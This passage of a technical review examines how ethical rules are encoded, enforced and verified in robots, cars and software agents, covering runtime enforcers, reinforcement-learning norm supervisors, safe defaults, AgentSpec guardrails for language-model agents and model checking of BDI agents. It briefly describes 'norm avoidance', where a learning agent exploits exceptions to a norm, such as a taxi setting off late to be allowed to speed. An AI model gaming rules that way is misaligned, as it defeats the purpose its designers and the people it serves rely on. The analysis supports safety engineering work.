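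One objection to the whole approach is that the ethically hard part is perception and prediction. Rules against firing on civilians or hitting pedestrians are easy to apply once every person in view has been correctly labelled. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) acknowledge that their formal approach assumes the facts are certain. They add that people choose and calibrate the sensors, and that the interpretation of the data depends on the designer. The machine must also recognize that it faces a dilemma, a problem they set aside.

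Better simulators would solve only part of this problem. Dennis and Fisher point out that simulation can predict a collision but not whether an action threatens someone's free will, and it probably can't predict how private information will spread among family members and health workers. They propose using a separate program to gather evidence for each kind of concern and a single logical arbiter to make the decision. This would at least clarify which program has to solve which problem.

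Defenders of explicit rules can reply that the final choice remains open to inspection. Bremner and colleagues' system records the robots' positions, the options, the predicted results, the rule that applied and the comparison that settled the choice. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that the 2014 robot combined its distance from the goal and the dangers to itself and others in a weighted sum. This made its choices harder to inspect, because the total doesn't show which consideration decided them.

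If the car hits the pedestrian, investigators could find in the log that the average detection score was 0.58, below the threshold of 0.6, so the fluent Ahead was false and the fault would lie in perception. If Ahead was true and the reasoner still permitted the car to drive on, the fault would lie in the rules. The two faults need different repairs, and investigators can't distinguish them this way in a system that maps images straight to steering commands.

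This is a good reply on accountability, but it doesn't help the pedestrian whom the detector missed. The log also doesn't show why the neural network gave a score of 0.58. And the threshold of 0.6 is itself an ethical choice, because lowering it would protect more pedestrians but cause more sudden stops, which endanger the people in the car behind. A designer could move that choice into the rules by giving the reasoner the probability, along with a rule such as "brake if there is at least a 20 per cent chance that someone is ahead". People could then dispute the 20 per cent, but the reasoner would have to calculate with degrees of belief, which takes far more computation than reasoning with fluents that are simply true or false.

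## Answering before a deadline

Benninger's do-no-harm checker took over twelve minutes on one 22-action puzzle, and the theorem prover for the trolley problem took more than two seconds. A robot that needs an answer sooner has to do part of the reasoning beforehand or do less of it. Its designers can turn a principle into simple rules or compute a good action for every state in advance. During operation, the robot can look only a short way ahead, use a method that has an answer ready whenever time runs out, or fall back on a fixed safe action. Each option saves time by dropping ethical distinctions that a slower reasoner could make.

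### Turning principles into rules

Nobody is waiting for an answer at design time, so people can discuss at length what a robot should do and write their conclusions as condition-action rules. The robot then only has to check which conditions hold. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents SLEEC@run.time, which monitors a working robot and changes its behaviour when such a rule requires it, an approach called runtime enforcement. (SLEEC stands for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.)

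The robot in their example helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet in a rehabilitation centre. It has nine rules, each with a default and, in most cases, some exceptions. The rule for training sessions goes roughly like this:

- If the patient is not exercising, then show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions: then offer encouragement,
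- unless the robot has already done that: then ask on the screen how to continue,
- unless exercising has caused a physical problem: then suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The program checks the conditions in order until it reaches a false one, then follows the instruction just before it. An exception applies only if every condition above it is true. If a patient completes all the repetitions and then has chest pain, the first exception is false, so the program stops there and the robot waits a minute before showing the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would try encouragement before interrupting a session. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control program.

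The mealtime rule has a similar gap. Its last exception alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but the two exceptions above it concern patients who are asleep and in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at the same risk gets only a reminder to eat.

Unlike a reasoner with an action theory, this system makes no predictions. The people who wrote the rule about encouragement predicted once, for all patients, whether it would push a tired patient into an injury. Similarly, the threshold for a room that is too warm is 26 °C, whoever is inside. If something happens that no rule covers, the system doesn't intervene.

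The system applies the rules to the robot in four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. A monitoring program turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". When a condition changes, a second program, the Enforcer, handles analysis and planning by sending the new values to a rule engine, which returns the robot's obligations. A third program translates the obligations into tasks and passes them to the robot's own task manager, which puts them ahead of any tasks already planned. Engineers can upload a new set of rules while the robot is running.

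### What the 750 tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 cases by giving the conditions random values, and recorded which obligations the rules imply in each. The system returned the expected obligations in every case. This is good evidence that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are good for patients. Engineers have to check the rules for conflicts separately.

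| Part of the system | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, from changed condition to obligation | 76.1 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms |
| Enforcer, including the rule engine | 43.6 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms |
| Rule engine alone | 1.68 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms |

Applying the rules took only about 2 per cent of the total time. Most of the rest was probably spent passing messages between programs and updating stored conditions. The Enforcer's maximum time is higher than the whole system's because the top row includes only runs that sent an obligation to the robot. The slowest runs were mostly at the beginning, probably while the rule engine, a Java program, was starting up. They didn't delay any obligations in the tests, but a patient could need help just after a restart.

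A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 1.1 metres in 76.1 milliseconds and 4.1 metres in 297 milliseconds. Neither delay matters much for a robot that talks to patients and moves at walking pace.

The delay on a working care robot would be longer than in the tests. There, a program on a small wheeled robot supplied the conditions, so no camera or microphone had to detect that a patient was in pain. The reasoning ran on an external workstation, which was connected by Wi-Fi and had a far more powerful processor than the robot. The measured time ended when the obligation arrived, but a real robot must also reach a stable state before it can safely change tasks. De Sanctis and colleagues repeated 250 cases on a laptop and report a mean of 0.113 milliseconds. This should presumably be 0.113 seconds, since the rule engine alone took over a millisecond on the workstation.

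They also demonstrated the training rule on a humanoid robot called ARI. The rule language can express "wake the patient within five minutes, otherwise alert a nurse", but ARI can't carry out that rule because the prototype doesn't yet implement time limits.

De Sanctis and colleagues measured how the rule engine's running time grows by testing it on 110 artificial rule sets. The time rose roughly with the square of the number of clauses, counting each default or exception as one clause. The care robot's nine rules have 23 clauses. A rule set with 80 clauses, about as large as a published one for cars, took 15 milliseconds, and sets with around 300 clauses took less than 300 milliseconds. At 600 clauses, the time would be around a second. This growth matters because the obvious way to close a gap like the one for chest pain is to add another clause.

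### Checking one move at a time

A machine trained by reinforcement learning follows a policy, which gives an action for every state. Writing rules for everything such a machine does is impractical. In *Enforcing Ethical Goals over Reinforcement-Learning Policies*, Neufeld and colleagues (2022) leave the policy unchanged and add a supervisor that filters its choices. They tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player clears a maze of food pellets while avoiding ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. The "vegan" version adds a norm against eating ghosts.

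Before each move, the supervisor translates the state of the game and the norm into a simple logic of obligations. A theorem prover computes which moves the norm forbids, and the policy selects its highest-ranked move from the rest. Over 1,000 games, the average number of ghosts eaten fell from 1.74 to 0.043 per game, while the share of games won hardly changed.

The prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 at most, because the logic allows a program to draw all its conclusions in linear time and the theory rarely exceeded fifty rules. When every available move broke the norm, the supervisor had to look for the least bad one, which took 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114. These dilemmas took about forty times as long as ordinary moves on average, so a designer who timed only ordinary moves would badly underestimate the delay in the cases that matter most.

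The procedure for dilemmas is also crude. It scores each move by the number of norms the move follows minus the number it breaks. Other things being equal, a move that breaks one grave norm therefore scores better than a move that breaks two trivial ones.

Looking only one move ahead leaves at most five moves to consider, compared with up to 3,125 sequences when looking five moves ahead. However, the supervisor will let Pac-Man walk into a corner where a ghost then blocks the only way out, because no single step breaks the norm. Neufeld and colleagues tried to prevent such traps with extra norms against entering dangerous areas. In one version, the areas around the power pellets counted as dangerous. Pac-Man lost every game because those areas also contained food it needed to win. When only the power pellets' own squares counted as dangerous, it won 13.9 per cent of games.

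Some of these defeats happened instead because the policy had learned to play without the norms and kept recommending a direction that the supervisor had blocked. When its second choice was to stand still, Pac-Man stayed in place until a ghost arrived. A household robot with a filter in front of its motors could get stuck in the same way at the door of a forbidden room.

### Training a policy with the norms

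An agent that learns the norms along with the task can take them into account when planning. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the same supervisor during training, where the theorem prover's conclusions determine when the agent is punished. The prover can then take as long as it needs, because training has no real-time deadline.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, applies a similar idea to a self-driving taxi. During training, two programs argue about which norms apply, one on behalf of the taxi company and the other on behalf of the police. The company's program may argue that a taxi is exempt from the ban on stopping in the road. The police program can reply that there is a parking space nearby, which restores the ban. If the taxi breaks a norm that survives the argument, it receives a violation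 score of −1. It learns to estimate this score separately from its ordinary reward:

| Action | Expected violation score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the road for the customer | −1 | 100 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 0 | 40 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 0 | 60 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | −1 | 80 |

The taxi keeps the actions with the best violation score, then chooses the one with the highest reward, which here is driving at 50. At run time, this takes only a few comparisons. Training for a world of 100 squares took about ten minutes on a laptop.

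After training, the designers can remove the two arguing programs from the taxi, which keeps the company's and the police's private information out of the vehicle. But this also removes the reasons for the scores. The taxi still has a score of −1 for stopping in the road, but no record that stopping was wrong because there was a parking space nearby. Alcaraz suggests reconnecting the programs after an accident to find out which norms applied. The table also gives an illegal stop the same score as driving 20 kilometres per hour over the limit, though one may be far more dangerous than the other.

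Alcaraz also warns of norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to exploit the exceptions to a norm. For instance, a taxi that is allowed to speed when its passenger is late could learn to set off late.

Here too, strict ranking causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out that if avoiding collisions always comes first, the best policy for a driverless car is to stay in the garage. They therefore accept slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one. Alcaraz's system has an optional tolerance that similarly lets the taxi accept a small risk of a violation for a higher reward.

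Computing policies in advance can take a lot of time and memory. The number of states an agent needs grows exponentially with the number of norms it has to track, and an earlier method needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory to find suitable punishments for two norms. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler use neural networks to avoid listing the states, but training one of their longer-trained policies takes around five hours on one processor core. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of punishments and trained five policies per combination, which at five hours each comes to 2,500 hours of processor time. According to AIhub, policies of this kind also need retraining whenever the norms change, whereas the operators of the care robot can upload a new rule.

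The resulting agents can still violate their norms. With the ban on eating ghosts, violations fell from about 3.7 per game to fewer than one per hundred games. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler then added a conflicting, higher-priority norm that required Pac-Man to eat a ghost early on. Agents trained with one method violated the new norm in 4 per cent of games, and those trained with another did so in 41 per cent, although both methods used the same written norms.

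### Stopping early

Anytime algorithms find a usable answer early and improve it for as long as time allows. A utilitarian planner can work this way by keeping the best plan it has found so far. If the planner has to stop early, the robot may rescue three people when it could have rescued four, but it still acts. A planner for ranked values can also stop early, because it deals with the most important value first. It might return a plan that protects life but takes no account of privacy.

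Interruptible methods suit prohibitions less well, because a do-no-harm check that is stopped early can't establish that a plan is permissible. A designer who insists on such methods will therefore tend to favour principles that rank plans rather than forbid them, possibly for reasons unrelated to ethics.

The robot in Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, settles conflicts in rounds, so it could in principle stop between them. In the example, the robot is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks for the way to a pharmacy. Both have told the robot beforehand how much priority various groups should get, on a scale from 1 to 5:

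| Who should get priority | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |

The robot negotiates with itself on behalf of both users, and neither learns anything about the other. It puts one person's request forward, reveals one reason per round, and judges the request by the other person's rankings. It starts with Bob's request and reveals that he is elderly. This is worth 2 to Alice, while her own reasons are worth 4 + 3 = 7 to her, so the robot rejects the request on her behalf. It then puts forward Alice's request and reveals that she has a small child. This is worth 5 to Bob, while his age is worth 4 to him, so the robot accepts on his behalf and stays with Alice.

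If the two sides can't agree, the robot applies a default such as first come, first served. Genuine emergencies override the whole procedure.

If the robot stops early, the result could depend on the order in which it considers the reasons, which makes that order morally important. Suppose the robot is already helping Bob when Alice interrupts, and it first reveals that she is in a hurry. Bob values this at 3 and his own age at 4, so the first round ends in a rejection. If time ran out then, the robot would stay with Bob by default, even though Alice's two reasons together are worth 8 by Bob's own rankings, twice as much as his.

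Reichert and colleagues tested ten fictional users in all 45 pairs, with each person in a pair taking a turn as the one who interrupts. All 90 results matched those the researchers had worked out by hand. Apart from a few outliers, decisions took between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds on a laptop, even with as many as 100 groups to rank. Starting the programs that hold the interrupting person's data took about one second of this. Most of the delay therefore comes from protecting privacy, because the robot starts these programs only when they are needed and deletes the data afterwards. Starting an empty set of programs in advance might remove much of the delay.

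All the tests took place in simulation with invented users. A delay of about a second is acceptable when somebody asks for directions, but it would be far too long if the robot had to decide which of two people to catch.

### The safe default

When a check fails or takes too long, many systems fall back on a fixed action. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use this approach for a robot arm. A language model reads a written description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

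risk = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

Here U is one minus the probability of the more likely label, and V is the variance of the two probabilities. The arm performs the task if the risk is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe pose.

The two extra terms, meant to account for the model's uncertainty, make no difference to what the governor can decide. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the risk always rises when p rises, so any threshold on the risk blocks exactly the same tasks as some threshold on p alone. The governor also has no explicit principle, so it can explain a refusal only by reporting a high score. The comparison with the threshold is the only symbolic step in the published algorithm.

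The model correctly classified about 73 per cent of 2,782 descriptions. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe cases, or nearly a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. Its error on new examples grew during training, a sign that it was memorizing the training data. The governor worked only with text in simulated tasks, so it did not have to detect physical hazards such as a hand near the gripper. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as real-time but give no response times.

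Moving to the safe pose is also an ethical choice. It is sensible if the arm is about to start a dangerous task, but not if the arm is supporting a patient or holding a pan of hot oil over someone's feet. A system that always defaults to this pose does not distinguish between these cases, and it treats inaction as harmless, as the do-no-harm principle does.

### Rules for cars and software agents

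Much of traffic law can be checked quickly because it consists of limits on speed and distance. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of automated driving, describes monitors that compare a planned path with such rules before the car follows it. If the path breaks a rule, the monitor rejects it or a safety supervisor steps in. One monitor in the survey continuously checks speed and the distance to other vehicles, and can trigger emergency braking. Another group proved that its checkers contain no programming errors that would make them miss a violation.

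Measured times for such monitors are short. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), an enforcer for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, took an average of 4.67 milliseconds per event. Its model has only five driving modes and a failure state. In *SENTIL* (2026), a small computer called a Raspberry Pi monitored sixty safety properties during two hours of real driving. It completed 612,000 cycles, or 85 a second, and detected 23 violations.

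These monitors don't represent the reason behind a rule. A limit on following distance protects people, but a monitor that only measures distance can't detect when keeping to the limit would endanger someone, for example when the car has to pull forward to make way for an ambulance. The designer has to foresee each exception and write it into the rule.

Engineers now place similar rules around language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or moving a robot. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule is triggered when a household robot is about to pour a liquid. If the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, the robot stops.

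With rules like this, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in the test, but it also completed fewer of the safe ones (54.3 per cent, down from 58.6). With the list, the robot doesn't have to spend time predicting what the water would do. But the list would also stop it from pouring cool water over a burnt hand, unless someone had added hands to the list.

Checking the conditions took 1.11 milliseconds on average for the household robot and 2.83 for an agent that writes code. The response can take much longer if a rule requires a person's approval or prompts the language model to reconsider, and Wang and colleagues set no fixed limit on how long either may take. Stopping is almost immediate, but of these responses it involves the least thought about the particular case.

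Wang and colleagues also applied their rules to driving software. Handwritten rules prevented the violation in all eight test scenarios, and rules written by a language model did so in five. One of the language model's rules makes the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop, so the rule would act too late at that speed. It would also cause needless jolts in slow traffic.

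Such systems are hard to compare on speed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found an overhead figure for only one of six enforcement systems, AgentSpec by Wang and colleagues. The survey says this figure covers driving, among other domains, but the AgentSpec paper reports times only for code and household tasks.

Many reports express the delay a check adds as a share of the agent's total running time, which makes almost any check look fast. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), evaluating a policy takes less than 0.05 milliseconds, but the complete procedure adds 33.3 milliseconds, mostly because it saves records to disk. That delay is about 1 per cent of a three-second call to a language model, but it would last 33 cycles in a motor controller that runs 1,000 times a second.

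*VIGIL* (2026) describes its enforcement as "effectively free" for coding agents at 4.38 seconds per run. Most of that time goes on one call to a language model, which translates written instructions into logical rules. The system can store and reuse the translation, and the check itself takes 0.27 seconds. Even that would be too slow for a car, which travels almost four metres in that time at 50 kilometres per hour.

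### From average times to a hard deadline

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* concludes that the enforcer meets strict timing constraints because it takes 4.67 milliseconds on average, but an average can't establish this. If one event in a thousand took a full second and the others averaged about 3.7 milliseconds, the overall average would be the same, and the car would travel 14 metres during the slow event.

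The longest time in a set of tests is more informative, but it isn't a guarantee either. None of the 750 runs by De Sanctis and colleagues took longer than 104 milliseconds. If those runs were independent and typical of real use, an engineer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 run in 250 exceeds that time. For a robot that makes one decision a second, that limit still allows a late answer about every four minutes. But the runs weren't typical, because the conditions were given random values, and in an emergency many conditions may change at once.

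Engineers use worst-case execution-time analysis to get the upper bound that a hard deadline requires. They first limit the number of steps by working out how many times each loop can repeat and which path through the program is longest. Next they find the longest time each step can take on the actual processor, including delays when data is not in fast memory or another core is using the same connection. Finally, they add the time the program may spend waiting for other software and for messages. The total must cover everything from the sensor to the motor.

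The time needed to check the care robot's rules is easy to bound because there are only 23 clauses. The surrounding software is harder to bound because Java programs may pause to free up memory, the Enforcer is written in Python, messages pass through a separate program, and a Wi-Fi connection can fail for seconds at a time. To get a firm limit, engineers could rewrite the rules as a short program without open-ended loops and run it on the robot's own controller. This is rarely possible with a general-purpose planner or a prover for first-order logic, because its search has either no limit or one far too large to be useful. The prover in the Pac-Man supervisor is easier to bound because its number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the theory.

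The monitor described in *SENTIL* performs the same operations whatever the sensor values are, and its response times were the same on empty motorways as at crowded junctions. Fixing the operations makes timing more predictable, but the operating system and the hardware can still cause delays.

A system with hard deadlines can include a slow reasoner if a separate timer triggers the safe default when no answer arrives in time. Engineers then have to guarantee the speed of the timer and the default, but not of the reasoner. In the tests of the care robot, a limit of 93 milliseconds would have triggered the default in about 1 case in 100.

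The robot would then act without ethical reasoning in the cases that take longest to reason about, which in the Pac-Man experiments were the dilemmas. One remedy is to prepare a different default for each activity. A robot arm holding a pan of hot oil could put it down before moving to its safe pose, and the reasoner could choose that default when the arm picks up the pan, while there is still time to compute it.

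## Checking that the running system matches its specification

The care-robot program by De Sanctis and colleagues followed its rules in every test, but one of those rules can leave a patient who has chest pain without a nurse. An engineer therefore has to check separately whether the rules are consistent and mean what their authors intended, whether the program follows them, and whether the whole machine follows them in actual use.

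### Finding conflicts and gaps in the rules

Lawyers, nurses and engineers may all contribute to a set of SLEEC rules, and their rules can clash. Feng, Townsend and colleagues built a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC to find such problems, which they describe in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024). Two of their example rules, for a robot that helps people get dressed, amount to this:

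- When a dressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them within 30 minutes.
- When any user asks the robot to open the curtains, it keeps them closed for 40 minutes.

If a dressed user asks at noon for the curtains to be opened, the first rule requires the robot to open them by 12:30 and the second forbids it until 12:40. To detect this conflict, the tool translates the rules into constraints on times and uses a solver to search for a timeline in which a dressed user asks and the robot breaks no rule. The solver proves that there is none, and the tool traces the proof back to the clauses that conflict.

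Other conflicts arise only in particular situations. Suppose the robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must keep them closed for 30 minutes after a dressed user makes a request. If it calls for support at noon and the user makes a request at 12:05, it can still open the curtains between 12:35 and 12:40. If the request comes at 12:10 and the curtains are still closed, the robot has not yet broken a rule but will have to break one.

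*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives a more serious example. One rule requires a robot to call the emergency services within 300 seconds of a smoke alarm. Another forbids the call if a person is on the floor and has not agreed to it. The rules conflict when the alarm goes off and somebody has collapsed.

The tool checks for five kinds of problem:

| Problem | What the solver looks for | There is a problem if |
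|---|---|---|
| Conflict in every situation | a timeline that triggers the rule and breaks no rule | none exists |
| Conflict in some situations | a history without violations, after which every continuation breaks a rule | one exists |
| Redundancy | a timeline that breaks this rule but no other | none exists |
| Excessive restriction | a timeline with a desired behaviour that breaks no rule | none exists |
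| Insufficiency | a timeline with an undesired behaviour that breaks no rule | one exists |

Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems and reviewed them by hand. The tool then checked each system's rules in 20 to 50 seconds on a laptop. It found 20 conflicts that arise in some situations, 8 redundancies, 2 excessive restrictions and 38 genuine gaps. Each conflict depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system measured, which helps explain why the reviewers missed them.

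The rules may still conflict even if the tool reports no problems, because it searches for only some of the conflicts that depend on the situation. The tool also can't find a gap unless somebody has described the undesired behaviour. This kind of check could have found the gap in the care robot's rules only if someone had listed "a patient has chest pain and no nurse comes" as a concern.

The same applies to desired behaviour. One pair of rules requires a robot to call for support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and to leave within 15 minutes of the call. Together they force it to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. The tool reports this as a problem only if someone has specified that the robot should be able to stay for half an hour.

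A rule's meaning also depends on how a program interprets "unless". The care robot evaluates an exception only if all the earlier ones apply, whereas a nurse might read each exception as independent. If the checker and the robot interpret "unless" differently, the checker tests a different set of rules from the one the robot follows.

Another way to test whether rules capture what people mean is to compare a machine's choices in dilemmas with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes one such test, the "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues. It could reveal a bad rule that is consistent with the others, but it covers only the dilemmas its designers include, and ethicists may disagree about the right choice.

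### Agents that rank their last resorts

Checking whether a program follows its rules is easier if the program stores the reasons for its actions explicitly. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores its beliefs about the world, its goals and what it is currently doing as separate data. A programmer writes its plans in advance, each with a trigger (such as the goal of avoiding a collision), a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps. The agent repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, selects a plan that applies and carries out a step.

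Ethan is a BDI language for controlling unmanned aircraft. Its developers describe the approach in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) and give the details in an earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans, which follow the Rules of the Air, are ethical. The ethical ranking matters only when those plans run out:

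1. The agent records each plan it tries for a goal and doesn't try it again.
2. If no untried plan applies, it asks an external planner for new ones.
3. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.
4. The agent chooses the plan whose most serious violation ranks lowest, and breaks ties by counting violations at each rank, starting with the most serious.

In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. The planner offers three routes, with higher ranks for more serious concerns:

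| Route | What the aircraft might damage or hit |
|---|---|
| Turn left | itself (1), runway lights (2) |
| Turn right | itself (1), a member of staff (3) |
| Continue straight on | a manned aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left. However, the printed program for this example lists the ranks in reverse, presumably by mistake, with 4 for damaging the agent's own aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned aircraft. Under the paper's definition, an agent with that list would continue straight into the manned aircraft while fully complying with its policy.

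### Trying every combination of beliefs

A model checker explores every way a program could run to find out whether a given property can fail. Dennis illustrates this with a robot that stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is one. The robot's sensors can produce countless readings, but the agent receives only two yes-or-no beliefs, so the model checker has four combinations to check.

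The property to check is that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. If it believes there is both an obstacle and a path, the obstacle rule and the path rule both apply. If the program acts on the first rule that matches and the path rule comes first, the robot drives on. The model checker would return this case as a counterexample, but someone who tested an obstacle and a path separately would miss it.

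Ethan's model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), explores the program that the agent will run, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains for the language on which Ethan is based. Engineers therefore don't have to show separately that a simplified model matches the code. If the agent has n beliefs that can each be true or false, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and because beliefs can change after every step, the checker also has to follow sequences of these combinations.

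The developers of Ethan checked a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three options:

- turning left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2);
- an emergency landing, which breaks the low-flying rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) or another aircraft (4);
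- returning to base, which risks hitting another aircraft (4).

The model checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved for each of the four concerns that whenever the chosen plan violates it, every untried alternative violates a concern at least as serious. Checking each of these four properties took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states.

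These four properties do not quite prove that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. An agent that chose the emergency landing over returning to base would satisfy all four, because both plans risk hitting another aircraft. But the landing also violates two other concerns. Dennis and colleagues note that similar properties can establish the stronger result. They also had to add beliefs and rules to the program just for the check, which they call undesirable because it could affect how the program runs. Whether the method scales to larger agents remained an open question.

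The scope of a proof depends on what the checker varies. In another check of the aircraft, the plans had no fixed content, and the checker tried every combination of concerns they could violate. With four concerns, each plan has 16 possible sets of violations, so three plans have 4,096 combinations. A proof of this kind still holds if the planner later produces different plans. A third check fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, and the aircraft landed on a road only if no field was available. That result is easier for an aviation authority to interpret, but it applies only to those plans.

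### Keeping verdicts checkable when the context changes

An ethical ranking or set of values that works during the day may fail at night. Dennis gives the example of a smart home that would not evacuate people. Safety has a value of 10, having the lights on and leaving the house each have a value of −1, and being able to see has a value of 2 or 0, depending on the context. People can leave only if they can see. The home follows the doctrine of double effect, so an action must do more good than harm.

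Suppose a fire breaks out at night, when being able to see has a value of 0. Turning on the lights subtracts 1 and adds nothing, so the home may not do it. If the home orders an evacuation in the dark, nobody gets out. Each value seems reasonable by itself, but together they make the evacuation fail.

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, make such changes of value explicit. Their system, JUNO, puts the HERA reasoner inside a BDI agent. Each context consists of a condition and a list of changes. For example, if there is a fire, leaving the house carries no penalty. Before each decision, JUNO returns to its default values so that the values for the night don't persist into the morning. It then applies the changes for every context that currently holds, uses HERA to determine which actions are permissible, and chooses one of them.

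Several contexts can hold at once, so the designers require that two contexts that can overlap must not set the same value differently. Fire and night can overlap safely if they change different values. But if someone adds a "party" context that sets the value of being able to see to 10, that conflicts with the value in the night context, because a party can take place at night. Without this requirement, the verdict could depend on which context the program applied last.

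AJPF can then explore every combination and sequence of contexts. Dennis and colleagues used it to prove that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. They proved this for a utilitarian agent and for a Kantian one, which may not use a person merely as a means. The Kantian principle only rules actions out, so the Kantian agent used utilitarian reasoning to choose among the rest. Dennis and colleagues report no running times.

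If a resident changes the values and the property fails, the counterexample gives the exact situation in which the home would not evacuate, so the problem is found before there is a fire. However, "eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that began evacuating after an hour would also satisfy the property. To rule that out, the designers would have to include time in both the model and the property.

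### Golog programs and other recent work

Researchers first proved properties of Golog programs by hand. In 2008, Jens Claßen and Gerhard Lakemeyer described a system that could prove them automatically but might never finish. Later work identified restricted classes of programs, including those with bounded action theories, for which a checker always reaches an answer.

*LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes how a program should make its open choices, instead of checking choices that a programmer has already made. For example, a robot that serves coffee may receive an order at any time and may drop a cup. The algorithm treats this as a game in which the robot controls some actions and the environment controls others, and the environment may act several times before the robot can respond.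 It looks for a policy that, whatever the environment does, completes the program and satisfies a requirement such as "every customer who orders gets coffee".

A policy found this way needs no separate proof that it meets the requirement in the model. If no such policy exists, the designer learns that the program can't guarantee the requirement. The computation can take very long. Even the standard version of the problem, with a fixed set of true-or-false facts, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially. Hofmann and Claßen's experiments show that the approach is still feasible in some domains with an unlimited number of objects.

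In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith (2025) build an abstract model in which each action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use a model checker to answer questions about it. According to Drechsler and Plump, the paper demonstrates the method on a drone and also considers changing environments and several agents. Unlike AJPF, the method checks a model instead of the program itself, so engineers also have to make sure that the model matches the program.

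### What a proof takes for granted

Dennis and colleagues qualify their result for Ethan by saying that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher likewise explains that verifying such an agent shows what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

If the aircraft's sensors in the runway example miss the member of staff on the right, the planner labels the right turn only with a risk to the aircraft (rank 1). The left turn also threatens the runway lights (rank 2), so the aircraft turns right and may hit the person. Every property of the agent's reasoning still holds, because the agent chose the best plan according to its beliefs.

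In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) apply verification to a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate BDI agent is responsible only for stopping it immediately if it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The researchers used AJPF to check the agent and another verification tool, Dafny, to check how it connects to the navigation software. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

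Their proofs don't cover the processing of sensor data, the software that carries messages between programs, or the safety of the whole robot. The requirement applies only to obstacles the robot detects. In the simulation, the robot converts a three-dimensional laser scan into a two-dimensional one, and the agent receives no information about obstacles lost in the conversion.

Stopping also takes distance. A robot that travels at half a metre per second and slows at 2 metres per second squared needs 6.25 centimetres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle detected at exactly 5 centimetres even if the agent reacted instantly.

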